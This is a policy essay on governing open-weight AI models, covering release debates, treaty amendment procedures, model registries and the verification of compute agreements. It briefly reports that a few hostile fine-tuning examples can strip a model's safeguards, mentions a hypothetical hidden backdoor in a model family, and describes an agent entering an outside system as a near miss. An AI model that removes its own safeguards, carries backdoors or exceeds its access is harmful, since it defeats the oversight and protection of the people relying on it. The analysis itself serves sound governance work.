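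In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative moves risk to places where it is harder to see, because people turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies or suppliers outside Western regulation. Restriction also hurts some countries more than others. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors needed for AI, while the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters. For most other countries, downloading a model that someone else has trained is one of the few ways to have AI they control.

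Gomes cites smuggled Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people evade restrictions on things that already exist elsewhere, but weaker evidence against withholding a new model, because nobody can obtain its weights unofficially unless someone steals them or publishes an equivalent. Gomes would build safeguards into chips so that others could verify what they were running, but acknowledges difficulties with older chips and civil liberties. An attacker with ordinary hardware would be unaffected for years.

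Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from most universities and start-ups, would be exempt from the tests.

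Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, someone might use a sufficiently capable model and widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. He thought testing should determine how dangerous open models are, and acknowledged that methods such as GRAM might make them safer.

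Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that declined to sign. Anthropic sells closed models, so its critics have reason to suspect self-interest. But Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and many other signatories sell hosting for open models or products built on them. Commercial motives are therefore weak evidence of which side is right.

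### Defenders, rivals and concentrated power

One reason to withhold a model is that developers can publish it later but can never withdraw it once it is out. If they wait six months and find nothing wrong, the public loses six months of benefits, whereas the harm from publishing a model that turns out to be gravely dangerous may continue for much longer. This argument applies only to models near a danger threshold, since delaying a weak translation model would protect nobody.

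How much waiting achieves depends on what other developers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring one unit of benefit a month. There is a 2 per cent chance that the model has a hidden danger, which would cause 25 units of harm a month for 40 months, or 1,000 in all. Six more months of testing would reveal the danger. Waiting would forgo about six units of benefit and avoid an expected 20 units of harm, so the developer should wait.

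Now suppose a rival will publish an equally dangerous model after four months. Waiting until then gives up four units of benefit and avoids only four months of risk, or an expected two units of harm, so on these figures the developer should publish. But if defenders used the four months to prepare, and so prevented a tenth of the later harm, waiting would avoid an expected 3.8 units of harm and the choice would be close. Supporters and opponents of release can therefore both be right about the same model if they have different expectations of rivals and defenders.

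The balance between attack and defence also varies by field. A company can use an open model to find and repair a flaw in its software, sometimes within hours. Updating equipment in thousands of hospitals may take much longer, and developing and distributing a vaccine longer still. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that open models can help defenders when closed ones refuse. It doesn't establish that everyone needs the weights, because a closed developer could give trusted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But the developer would have to approve the right people before an emergency, and may leave out smaller organisations.

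The case for open release is stronger when the concern is dependence on a model's developer. After the June order, no foreign customer could be certain of keeping access to an American closed model. Brookings also fears that a few dominant companies would gain too much influence over the rules that govern them. Publishing weights reduces these companies' power but does not spread it evenly, because most people would still need a hosting company to run a model as large as Kimi K3. However, they could choose between hosts, which users of a closed model often cannot do.

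Amodei worries about a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the strongest model and uses it for military superiority or repression. He notes that such a government might train the model in secret, and rules on publishing weights would then make no difference. Chip controls address that danger more directly. Governments should not cite it to restrict a French university's release, or cite the benefits of that release to justify publishing a model that helps people make weapons.

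### What an international body could add

An international body could start by arranging common tests. *Beyond the Binary* describes two decisions made in 2025. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek openly published an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But because the two companies had not used a common test, outsiders could not properly compare their decisions.

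Besides common questions, laboratories would need to agree on how much hostile training to attempt, which tools the model could use, which existing models to compare it with and what result should stop a release. Otherwise one laboratory might attack a model for a week and another for an afternoon, and both would report that it had passed. The body could keep the most sensitive tests secret while publishing their scope and the amount of effort behind each result. OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss, describing its methods only in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

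Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's tests instead of repeating them. A car approved in one country can then usually be sold in another. Published weights are available in every country, whether or not it recognised the approval, so the most lenient approving country in effect decides for all of them. For models near a danger threshold, governments would do better to recognise test results but require a second laboratory to confirm them before release. A country without its own testing institute could then avoid relying solely on the developer's home government.

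A credible finding of danger by one laboratory could also pause a release while other laboratories checked the finding. Governments might abuse this power to delay a foreign competitor, so the pause should have a short time limit, and the laboratory should have to share its evidence with the others. Models well below the threshold should not need international approval, because small developers would bear most of the delay for little gain in safety.

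The hardest problem arises when one country allows a release after others have withheld comparable models. The body could reduce the damage by getting advance notice and early access for other countries' testers and for people who protect banks, hospitals and power networks. China's draft export rules would require developers to notify the government before publishing restricted models, and the government could pass that notice on. If the release went ahead, the body could test the model immediately and tell defenders what the model can do.

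The body would also have to reconsider the models that other countries had withheld. Once an equivalent is public, keeping them closed brings less benefit and puts cautious developers at a commercial disadvantage. But the body should not approve them automatically, since a second model might be easier to run or more dangerous in another field. Automatic approval could let one reckless release lead to many others that nobody had properly compared.

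Countries will have more reason to accept restraint if they can still use the withheld models. An agreement could guarantee them hosted access for medicine, research and defence that no single government could suddenly cut off. This would meet part of Gomes's objection, although users would still depend on someone else's machines. Amodei thinks testing would have to include China to be effective, and that limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because China would also be at risk. A common test for whether a model helps people make such weapons would be a more realistic start than a general agreement on open weights.

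## Rules that can change as fast as the models

Even a narrow agreement on AI-assisted biological weapons would need frequent revision, because new models may have abilities that its drafters never thought to test for. Treaties are hard to revise because they normally bind only the states that accept them. Diplomats have to agree on a text, each government has to get approval at home, often from a parliament, and the change takes effect only when enough governments have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention took twelve years to negotiate, according to the Denver Journal of International Law and Policy. States began signing it in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997.

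Changing a treaty can be harder than making one. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had this problem with its 1960 convention on safety at sea. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but two-thirds of the parties had to accept each set, and according to IMO's *Conventions* none received enough acceptances. As more states joined, the number required grew larger than the number that had been needed to bring the convention into force. The IMO still uses a two-thirds rule to amend its own founding treaty. Amendments it adopted in November 1993 took nine years to come into force, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, and in mid-2026 i-law still listed a set from December 2021 as not in force.

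### Silence as consent

In 1974 governments replaced the safety convention with a new one, known as SOLAS, which treats silence as consent for most technical rules. The IMO calls this tacit acceptance. Article VIII, which i-law reproduces, sets out the steps:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it for at least six months.
2. The IMO's safety committee adopts it by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.
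3. Governments have two years to object, or as little as one if the committee so decides.
4. The amendment comes into force six months later, unless more than a third of the parties have objected, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage.

A state that objects does not have to follow the new rule, but other states may then refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that subject.

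The whole process takes at least two years, and usually longer. According to the dates in FCDO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026), a British government publication, one recent set of changes took 599 days from adoption to entry into force and another took 938, on top of the six months' circulation. Some of the delay is deliberate. Under IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention*, changes normally take effect on a four-year cycle, with shorter periods only in exceptional circumstances.

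The attacks of 11 September 2001 were such a circumstance. IMO committees drafted a new security regime for ships and ports in just over a year, according to the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual (2002), and a conference adopted it in December 2002. Even though governments badly wanted the rules, they came into force only in July 2004, 1,024 days after the attacks (UN News, *Strict new UN-sponsored maritime anti-terrorism measures come into force*, 2004).

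Tacit acceptance has worked less well for a plan that would cost the industry a great deal. In October 2025, IMO members met to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for marine fuel and charge ships for excess emissions. The framework would amend MARPOL, a pollution convention under which tacit acceptance takes at least 16 months after adoption. Some states proposed explicit acceptance instead, which could have delayed the framework indefinitely. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that members never voted on which procedure to use because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn and members postponed the meeting for a year.

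When the year was up, several delegations were arguing that MARPOL's air pollution rules could not include compulsory payments at all, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The talks ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that governments will now negotiate a new text and that the rules would start in 2029 at the earliest. States that expect a rule to be expensive will evidently fight over the fast procedure itself. An AI body that tried to ban a profitable kind of model this way could face similar opposition.

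### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure from which no state can opt out. Its parties can "adjust" how quickly they phase out a chemical that the protocol already controls. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting, according to the treaty text reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry. If the parties can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds every party six months after the official notice, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

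In practice, adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take seven or eight months from adoption to entry into force. The adjustments adopted in London in 1990 took 251 days, based on the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Those adopted in Vienna in 1995 took 242 days and those adopted in Quito in 2018 took 224, based on the dates in two United Nations notices, *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) and *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). The wait before adoption can be much longer because the parties normally meet only once a year. A proposal filed five months before one meeting misses the deadline and has to be held for the next meeting, seventeen months after it was filed.

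The procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding a new group requires an ordinary amendment, which each state must ratify. The parties agreed in October 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in refrigerators, and the change came into force in January 2019. States probably accepted the binding vote because they knew in advance what it could affect. An AI agreement could do the same by naming a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and letting a vote change the test score at which duties begin.

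### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by intended use. Under this "general purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A waterworks may keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that puts the same chlorine in a shell has made a chemical weapon. The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection.

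In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent that was not in any of the schedules. The criterion already made this a use of chemical weapons, so it was illegal without an amendment to the treaty. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the much longer process of adding such agents to the schedules.

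The United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed changes to the convention's schedules on 16 October 2018. Under *Article XV*, such changes don't need ratification. The Executive Council makes a recommendation, which is approved if no state objects within 90 days. The Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, but later rejected a competing one from Russia. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all the parties. Russia dropped its objection once the others accepted a modified version of its own proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, and the conference adopted both in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the official notice, according to the organisation that administers the convention (OPCW,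 2020). That was 600 days after the first proposal and 826 days after the attack.

The new list was out of date within three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. Kelle concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to apply a general prohibition, and recommends that states reaffirm and clarify the criterion.

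An AI treaty could similarly prohibit anyone from building, altering or supplying a model for the purpose of mass killing or attacking essential services, whatever the model or technique. This would cover a criminal who fine-tuned an open model for an attack, even if the method was new, but not a developer who published the same model to help hospitals, because that purpose is legitimate. For chemicals, the convention partly addresses this gap by considering quantity, since a company with far more of a poison than its business needs would have to explain why. Quantity means little for a file that anyone can copy. The treaty would therefore still need a list of dangerous abilities, so that well-meaning developers know what they must test for before release.

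### A dangerous ability, in days

Suppose that on 1 January testers discover that an open-weight model can break into a hospital's network and disable its equipment without human help. On the same day, a government proposes adding this ability to an international list. Listing it would require hosts to stop offering models that have it, cloud companies to refuse to run them, and developers to test for it before publishing new models.

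The table counts six months as 182 days and assumes that a meeting takes place as soon as the rules allow.

| Procedure | Calculation | Days until the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, legal minimum | 182 + 365 + 182 | 729 |
| SOLAS, at the speed of the faster recent example | 182 + 599 | 781 |
| Montreal Protocol, at the speed of 2018 | 182 + 224 | 406 |
| Chemical schedules, if nobody objects | 90 + 90 + 180 | 360 |
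| Chemical schedules, at the speed of the Novichok case | 600 | 600 |
| General purpose criterion | Already in force | 0 |

The measured lag between closed and open models is four to seven months, or about 122 to 213 days. If the testers had found the ability in a closed model, the fastest listing procedure, which takes 360 days, would still have finished 147 to 238 days after an open model was likely to match it. In the example, the ability is already in an open model, so the lag provides no extra time. If people made derivatives of that model as fast as they have of Qwen, about 200 a day, there would be 72,000 by the end of the 360 days.

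### What staff could decide

Much of the delay comes from giving governments time to object and prepare. A body could act sooner by making a listing provisional. A second laboratory might have 21 days to confirm the finding, a technical panel seven days to decide, and governments 14 days in which a third of them could block the decision. The listing would take effect after 42 days and lapse after six months unless the members confirmed it. For an ability found in a closed model, the listing would take effect at least 80 days before an open model was likely to match it.

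International drug control provides a precedent for updating rules quickly. Under a 1961 convention, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs can require states to control a new substance provisionally while the World Health Organization assesses it.

National law could still delay the response. Australia had to amend its own regulations to apply the Novichok listing, according to DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. It finished on the day the listing took effect, having known about the decision for about six months. To act within 42 days, a state would need a law that automatically applied changes to the international list. Many parliaments would refuse to let foreign officials create crimes this way, but they might accept it if a provisional listing only required companies to test, delay a release or warn customers.

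The older treaties give some idea of which rules should be quick to change. Under SOLAS, states must still explicitly accept changes to the main articles. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves its quick procedure for the schedules and other administrative or technical matters, and any other amendment fails if a single state votes against it.

An AI body's staff could reasonably correct a faulty test, add a new one in an agreed area of risk, record which models had failed and revise the form for incident reports. States would have to consent to adding a new area of risk, compulsory payments, inspectors' access to laboratories or a permanent ban. Compute thresholds fall in between. Lowering one from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would bring many more companies under the rules, though it looks like a technical change. States could let staff lower a threshold by up to a factor of three a year, to keep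 pace with more efficient training, and decide on larger reductions themselves.

### Standards in numbered versions

The Novichok case partly supports Kong and colleagues' preference for a GitHub-like platform over "periodically convened sessions". Of the 600 days, 232 passed between the Russian objection and the conference's decision. A body in permanent session might have saved most of those 232 days, if Russia had been willing to settle sooner. The other 368 days were not spent waiting for a meeting.

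The platform would publish the body's standards and the code for its public tests. Suppose the current version is 4.2, and a researcher in Nairobi proposes a longer time limit for the cyber test, with results from five models as evidence. Other people comment, software reruns the test on a reference set of models, and reviewers check the results. If they approve, the standard becomes version 4.3, and anyone can see what changed, who proposed it and who agreed. Developers would state which version they had used, so that nobody compared scores from different tests by mistake. Version numbers could also show who had authority to make a change. Staff could issue version 4.3, but only states could approve version 5.0, which would create new duties.

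The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has worked in a similar way for decades. Anyone can join its mailing lists and criticise a draft. Working groups look for "rough consensus", which means they have dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. A steering group then approves the text, and participants can appeal. A published standard keeps its number and never changes, though a later one may replace it.

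The task force is a good model for openness and record-keeping, but it isn't especially fast. The first draft of TLS 1.3, which encrypts connections to websites, appeared in April 2014, and the final standard in August 2018. Experts took longer to agree on it than the chemical convention's members took to list Novichok. A public platform would speed up small corrections, but people will probably still need time to resolve disagreements about difficult questions.

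### A registry of models and incidents

The platform could also hold a registry of models. Each entry would list the file's hash, its parent models, any teacher model whose answers the developer used for distillation, the tests it had passed and a contact person. Recording teacher models would add distillation, which today's family trees leave out. If testers found a hidden backdoor in IBM's Granite 3.1, they could use the registry to warn the people responsible for the other 146 models in its family.

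Hosting sites would be the best place to collect this information, because they could require it before listing a model. Uploaders will sometimes make mistakes or lie, so the sites would need to compare some models' weights with those of their supposed parents. Criminals could still keep private copies unregistered, but because downloads are so concentrated, a registry that began with the most popular models and their descendants could be useful long before it was complete.

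Incident reports would show which registered models were causing trouble. Each report should include the exact version, what happened, how someone noticed, and whether other models might have the same fault. Near misses should be reported too, such as when an agent enters an outside system but does no damage. Companies have little reason to volunteer these if a regulator will punish them for it. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI body could offer similar protection to developers and hosting companies, but not to those who acted deliberately or hid earlier incidents.

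### Who approves changes, and who sees them

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, but the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. The maintainers of a global AI standard would have a good deal of power, and companies and governments would try to influence them.

Some infiltrators would be patient. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, became one of its maintainers and then inserted a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer found it almost by accident. Critics of open development can cite the case as an example of infiltration, while supporters can point out that an outsider caught the backdoor because the code was public.

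Public review doesn't help much if the people in charge can ignore it. In 2007 two researchers showed that a random-number generator recommended by NIST could contain a backdoor. NIST did not withdraw it until 2014, after leaked documents suggested that American intelligence was responsible for the backdoor. An AI body should therefore require at least two people from different countries, with no financial interest in the result, to approve each change, and it should publish their reasons. Anyone who has submitted evidence of a serious fault should be able to appeal to people who did not approve the change. The body should not judge a change by the number of its supporters, because a company could have AI agents write thousands of plausible comments.

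Some of the evidence would have to stay private. Readers of a public proposal to test whether models can make a particular pathogen might learn which pathogen to try. CVE, a shared catalogue of software flaws that the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999, offers a partial solution. Hundreds of organisations around the world can assign numbers to flaws, and they can reserve a number before publishing any details. Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, often with a deadline of about 90 days, so that a repair is ready when the flaw becomes public.

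An AI body could also publish a numbered notice giving only the field and severity of a finding, and share the details with a small group of testers and defenders. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair the copies people already have, so publishing the details when a deadline ran out might help attackers more than anyone else. The body would have to judge each case by whether hospitals, banks or vaccine makers had been able to prepare, and some findings might have to stay secret indefinitely. Outsiders could not check secret findings, so reviewers from rival states should have access to the evidence.

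CVE also shows the risk of relying on one government. In April 2025 its American funding was about to lapse when officials extended the contract. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, must follow American law, and in 2019 it restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions. Git, the software on which GitHub is built, makes this risk easier to guard against because every full copy of a project includes its history. Each member state could keep its own copy of the public standards and keep using them if the main site became unavailable.

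### Why a state would follow the standard

Companies mostly follow internet standards because their products would otherwise fail to connect with everyone else's. A dangerous model works without passing a safety test, so a developer has no such reason to use the platform's standards. Shipping is a closer comparison, because a ship has to enter foreign ports, where inspectors can check its certificates and stop it from leaving if it is unsafe. A flag state that ignores the rules therefore causes trouble for its own shipowners. Governments could impose a similar check on companies that host models or sell services built on them, but not on a file that someone downloads at home.

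The platform would therefore need a treaty behind it. States could agree in advance to apply each minor version unless they objected within a fixed period, as they do with technical changes to SOLAS. A state that objected would have to give its reasons publicly, and others could refuse to rely on its test results. Governments would have a reason to take part in drafting, since they would be bound by the result unless they objected. The treaty probably wouldn't dissuade a government that wanted to publish a dangerous model for strategic reasons.

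## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

A government that stops its developers from publishing a dangerous model will want to know that other governments are doing the same. If they aren't, it may lose business and influence to a rival and still face the danger. How much it can find out depends mostly on what governments have promised one another.

### Breaches that outsiders can see

| Promise | What another state could see | Place in an agreement |
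|---|---|---|
| Not to publish models that fail an agreed test | The published file, which anyone can download and test | A firm duty on states |
| To declare large training runs | A big site and its power use, but not what the chips are doing | A firm duty, backed by inspections |
| To limit automated AI research inside companies | Very little without access to the company | Only with monitoring inside data centres |
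| To stop people removing safeguards | An altered model on a public site, but not the training | Duties on hosting sites |
| To stop people keeping or running private copies | Usually nothing | None |

A forbidden release is the easiest of these breaches to prove. Laboratories in different countries can compare hashes to confirm they have the same file, then run the agreed test on it. They may still disagree about who published it, since an anonymous uploader could have stolen the weights.

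At the other extreme, small fine-tuning runs are too small for any inspector to notice. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten hostile examples and less than $0.20 of computing were enough to undermine a model's safeguards.

Whether outsiders can detect a large training run depends partly on the size of the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

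The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 chips, or possibly even 100,000. Satellites would probably miss a 2,000-chip site, which in under four months could train a model with twice the computing used for DeepSeek's R1. They could also miss a much larger training run divided among ten sites of 3,000 chips each.

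An agreement should set its firmest commitments for public releases, large computing sites, and the conduct of hosting and cloud companies, where breaches would be visible. For private fine-tuning and use, states could commit to passing suitable criminal laws and helping with one another's investigations. Other governments can check whether a state has done that, but not whether it has prevented every forbidden copy.

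*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because it limits how far governments can intrude, but they admit that a leading model might be dangerous even when few people use it.

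### Ways of checking large-scale computing

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a verifier has to check: that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no large hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will cheat on whichever claim is hardest to check, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if the state can easily build a secret one.

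Using several methods together can make a breach more likely to be detected. If three independent methods each had an even chance of detecting a breach, together they would detect it about 88 per cent of the time. They would do worse if one official could interfere with all three. The table draws on Baker and colleagues and on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use.

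| Method | What it can detect | Maturity | Secrets it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Conflicts between a state's account and other evidence | Usable now | Sites and owners; in detailed versions, weights, data and code |
| Chip records and location checks | Chips that have gone missing or moved | Mainly needs engineering | Who owns the chips and where they are |
| Site inspection | Extra chips, missing chips, signs of tampering | Usable now | Building layout, security and other customers' equipment |
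| Power monitoring | Heavy computing that no declaration explains | Usable now for rough estimates | When a site is busy |
| Network monitoring | Forbidden training disguised as permitted work | Needs research and testing | Possibly everything that passes between chips |
| Rerunning declared work | False accounts of a training run | Needs research | Weights, training data and code |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Usable now, reliability unknown | Whatever staff know |

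Chip records would start at the factory, because so few companies make advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these estimates, think that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips may be in ordinary use, but if they were as fast as H100s, 3 per cent of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

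A chip can also help to verify its own location. A trusted server sends it a coded request and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years.

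Site inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers with the records, but they can't watch every machine continuously. Power meters and network data could fill some of the gaps. Researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even honest operators would set off many false alarms. If 10 jobs in 1,000 were undeclared training runs, and the classifier missed 5 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other jobs, it would flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be real breaches. Inspectors would need another method to tell the breaches from the false alarms.

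Network monitoring could give verifiers more detail about how a site used its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips. This would give verifiers raw evidence to compare with the site's declarations.

A verifier could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the weights at regular intervals and record the data used in each interval. The verifier would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training and see whether it got the same results. If a run had 1,000 intervals and the developer had falsified 50, repeating 60 would expose at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If the developer had falsified only five, the chance would drop to about 26 per cent. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating 60 intervals would take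 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier would need a substantial data centre of its own.

Repeating a run shows that it took place, but the site's chips may also have done other work. Verifiers would therefore have to add up all the declared work and use power readings to compare the total with what the chips could have done. At a site capable of 10^26 FLOP over the period being checked, a 3 per cent error could hide almost as much computing as DeepSeek used to pre-train R1.

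Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and a secret project with thousands of chips would need quite a few staff who could report it. Baker and colleagues suggest programmes that let staff privately report a narrow set of breaches. They don't know how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Staff in an authoritarian state would take a much greater risk by speaking up.

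The more technical methods may take years to develop. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They favour devices outside the AI chips, such as network monitors, which engineers might design and install within months. New features inside chips would take years to spread, and a rival government could not fully check a finished chip without destroying it. By Ansari's figures, meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

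Because AI is changing quickly, states would have to begin with declarations, inspections and whistleblowers, and add better equipment later. They could also prepare before agreeing on any limits. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop verification measures. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

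### Surveillance and secrecy

Many people will object that all this is intrusive surveillance. Data centres hold medical records, private messages and company secrets, and an inspector could be a spy. Ansari also raises a political objection to chips that an outside authority can switch off remotely, because whoever held that power could use it against other countries.

The objection becomes more serious as the threshold falls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would monitor clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 H100s. This monitoring would include many university laboratories. Inspectors would visit far fewer places under the RAND paper's threshold of thousands of chips.

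Supporters reply that governments already monitor many private businesses, and that the draft treaty's methods have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, increasingly supplements inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. Supporters also argue that verifiers can check a model without seeing it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected the code for a test together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. People can write code that reports only an agreed result, such as pass or fail, whereas a human inspector might remember a secret.

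For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. A developer's machines would produce a short code, much like a hash, for each piece of data they used. The developer would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where the codes would show whether it was the same data. The verifier could then run its tests there without either side seeing the other's secrets, including the verifier's test questions.

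Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep out the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. Nobody has yet built the neutral centre. These replies are therefore fairly convincing for large commercial sites, but much less so for military ones. They would not justify monitoring home computers, where no current method could reliably find a copied model without searching everyone's files.

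Baker and colleagues point out that governments might also be able to replace some broad export bans with narrower conditions if buyers could prove what they used advanced chips for.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system in which most inspectors would work for their own governments. It would operate roughly as follows:

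1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards.
2. Each state writes them into its law and polices its own companies.
3. The organisation reviews whether the state has suitable laws and can enforce them, and certifies the state if it does.
4. Certified states refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to them.
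5. Eventually, a state must impose these trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate.

The last step is meant to stop governments from leaving enforcement to others, which each would prefer because punishing another country is expensive. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, a government has to act to avoid enforcing them. But Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, other states might follow and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

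Aviation works in a similar way. If a country doesn't meet international safety standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar its airlines from flying to the United States. Countries can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

Certifying states has two practical advantages. A company's most valuable methods stay with its own government, which reduces the risk that an international inspector will pass them to a rival. And a small country without enough experts can ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

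Under one version, governments would license developers, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP. R1 was trained with more than three times that much compute. Licensed developers would also have to prevent unauthorised copying and some kinds of fine-tuning, which they could not do after publishing the weights. The organisation would therefore need separate rules for open release.

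Import restrictions are also designed for goods that are sold. A company in a certified state can download a model from an uncertified state without paying or going through customs, so the company's government would have to enforce the restriction by inspecting domestic businesses.

### Lessons from money, uranium and ozone

Trager and colleagues partly modelled their proposal on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other governments review each member's laws and check whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. The task force puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks elsewhere then become more cautious about doing business with them.

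An AI body could review results in the same way, and might check how quickly a state's hosting companies had removed a forbidden model or whether its cloud companies had ever refused to run one. A public list could also warn investors and customers without anyone having to prove every breach in court. But money launderers usually have to return to a bank eventually to spend their money, whereas a thief with a copied model can use it for years without returning to a company that might refuse service.

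The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews each of the agency's methods for what it could offer AI governance. The basic method is accounting. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 80, they look for the missing 10.

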